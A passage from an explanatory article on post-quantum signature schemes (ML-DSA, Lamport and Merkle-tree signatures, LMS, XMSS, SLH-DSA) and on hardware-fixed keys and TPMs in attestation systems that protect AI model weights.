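4. Anyone can then compute Az − ct = 814 − 75 = 739, which leaves 32. Its leading digit is also 3, so hashing it with the message gives the same challenge, and the signature is valid.

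The check works because Az − ct equals w − ce, and the error ce is usually too small to change the leading digit. The mask y hides the secret s, but some values of z would still reveal a little about it, so the signer discards them and starts again with a new mask. The real method takes about four or five attempts on average.

A forger has to find a small z that passes the check without knowing s, which is a lattice problem when A is a large grid. Schneier was at first surprised that the NSA would respond to AI discoveries by recommending newer algorithms, since cryptographers have studied these less and AI might find more flaws in them. Anthropic's November lattice attack makes this worry reasonable, but Anthropic tried and failed to extend the attack to systems in use. In the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, the company still ranked ML-DSA and ML-KEM among the strongest public-key methods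 available.

ML-DSA is also harder to adopt than ML-KEM. Valsorda writes that support for it is much less common than support for hybrid key exchange. A developer who controls both the signing tool and the servers that load the weights can adopt ML-DSA sooner than a public website can.

### Signatures from hash functions alone

A developer who doesn't want to depend on lattices can use hash-based signatures. The simplest kind, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, signs one message. For a three-bit hash, the signer picks six random secrets, two for each bit, and publishes the hash of each secret as the public key:

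| | First bit | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret for 0 | a₀ | b₀ | c₀ |
| Secret for 1 | a₁ | b₁ | c₁ |

To sign a file whose hash is 101, the signer reveals a₁, b₀ and c₁. Anyone can hash these and compare the results with the public key. A forger who wants to sign 111 needs b₁, and can get it only by finding a preimage of its published hash.

The key is safe for only one signature. If the signer also signs a file with the hash 110, the two signatures together reveal both secrets for the last two bits. A forger could then sign any hash that starts with 1.

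To sign many files, the signer creates many one-time keys and hashes them together in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. That last hash is the public key. Each signature includes the hashes needed to connect its one-time key to the top. A tree with 20 levels covers about a million signatures and needs only 20 of these hashes. (Google plans to use similar trees to keep post-quantum web certificates small.)

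NIST has standardised two versions of this design, LMS and XMSS. The signer has to keep track of which one-time keys it has used, and restoring a signing device from a backup could make it use one twice. A third standard, SLH-DSA, avoids this problem by combining many trees, but its signatures are much larger:

| Method | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve, P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
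| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| LMS, about a million signatures | 56 bytes | 1,772 bytes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |
| SLH-DSA, small signatures at the highest security level | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes |

Signature size hardly matters for model weights, because even a 30-kilobyte signature is about one seventy-millionth the size of a two-terabyte file, and a developer signs each release only once. The strength of hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA depends on how hard it is to invert the hash function. The smallest version of SLH-DSA shortens its hashes to 128 bits and is roughly as strong as AES-128.

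CNSA 2.0 allows LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware. They suit firmware because a manufacturer issues few releases, and a chip needs only a hash function to check the signature. ML-DSA is a better choice for attestation because a chip may sign reports constantly, and with LMS or XMSS it would have to keep a reliable count of the one-time keys it has used through every reset.

### Keys fixed in hardware

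Some keys are hard to replace because manufacturers build them into the chip. The code that checks a chip's first piece of firmware often sits in permanent memory, along with the hash of the manufacturer's public key. If that code accepts only RSA or P-256 signatures, no update can make it accept another kind.

Attestation keys are often easier to change. Intel's processors sign their reports with software that Intel can update, so Intel could in principle add a new signature method to chips already in use. But the chip checks a signature before installing an update, and an attacker who can forge that signature can install malicious firmware. The manufacturer therefore has to make the change while the old method is still secure.

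Adding a stronger signature doesn't help if the service still accepts the weaker one. Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only after the last vulnerable root is gone. A key service that accepted either ML-DSA or P-256 reports would be as easy to fool as one that accepted only P-256.

TPMs, the security chips many servers use to prove their identity, have a similar problem. According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, and RSA signing is much slower. He argues that a weak key in hardware may still be safer than a strong key on a disk. He estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most tens of thousands of dollars, so breaking P-256 increases the risk only if it costs less than that.

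That argument works for one company's laptops but not for a manufacturer's root key. If Cook's range is right, breaking a root key might cost about as much as training a leading model. A state could find that worthwhile, because the key would let it fake reports to every key service that trusts the manufacturer. A developer that can't replace the chips could have its key service accept only chips on a list, so an attacker would need more than the root key.
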